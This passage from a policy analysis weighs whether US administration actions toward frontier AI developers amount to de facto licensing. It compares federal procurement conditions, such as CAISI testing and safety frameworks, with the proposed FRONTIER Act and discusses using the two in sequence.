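Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps, together with the unpublished testing framework, amount to licensing. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic, and warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Conner repeats the licensing argument in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare.

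The administration says the system is voluntary, and the June order disclaims licensing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, then signed an accord with the heads of six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but it too warned that classified benchmarks and federal decisions could turn voluntary review into gatekeeping.

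Conner is right about the effect on these two companies. OpenAI had no known legal duty to limit its release, but after June 12 it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt the company. However, two cases do not show that every frontier developer needs permission, and an ordinary licensing system would include published criteria and a way to appeal.

The June action also shows that officials can reach a developer without contracts. Anthropic was already fighting its exclusion from federal business, so a threat to stop buying would have had little effect. A published contract condition would have less reach than an export order, but developers could read it in advance.

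The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency's decision not to buy a model probably would not count as a restriction, but a developer might argue that a government-wide ban on buying it did. The sponsors' summary says that state procurement rules would remain in force but does not mention federal ones, so Congress should explicitly exempt federal purchasing.

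### Conditions now and a statute later

The two routes can also work in sequence, as ARI proposed in its May letter. Agencies would first require CAISI tests and a safety framework by contract. The contract would let developers meet any overlapping terms by complying with a federal law on frontier models, once Congress passed one. It would then add only what the agency needs as a buyer, such as a test of the finished product and incident reports to the agency. Developers would not have to pay for two audits of the same framework.

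This sequence would partly solve a problem that Khan sees in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could override state laws years before the federal standards meant to replace them were ready. Contract conditions could remain in force in the meantime, but only for developers whose models the government uses.

Early contract conditions could also build the capacity that a law would need. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that even the voluntary June order creates "scaffolding" for mandatory rules, because it requires a benchmark for dangerous capabilities. Contracts would add a steady supply of models to test and a reason to fund CAISI. The testing experience would be useful because, as Khan notes, there are still no accepted ways to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself.

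But the conditions could also take the place of a law. If the leading developers already take the tests, Congress may decide the problem is solved, even though the conditions would not cover developers that do not sell to the government. Opponents of a statute already make similar arguments. The James Madison Institute, for example, says developers could share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release without new legislation.

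The precedents are mixed, since FedRAMP eventually became law but the secure-software attestation did not. Waiting for Congress could also mean delay. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Agencies could start with contracts and reduce the risk of complacency by having CAISI publish a yearly count of the frontier models that developers released without a test, so that Congress could see how much the contracts were missing.
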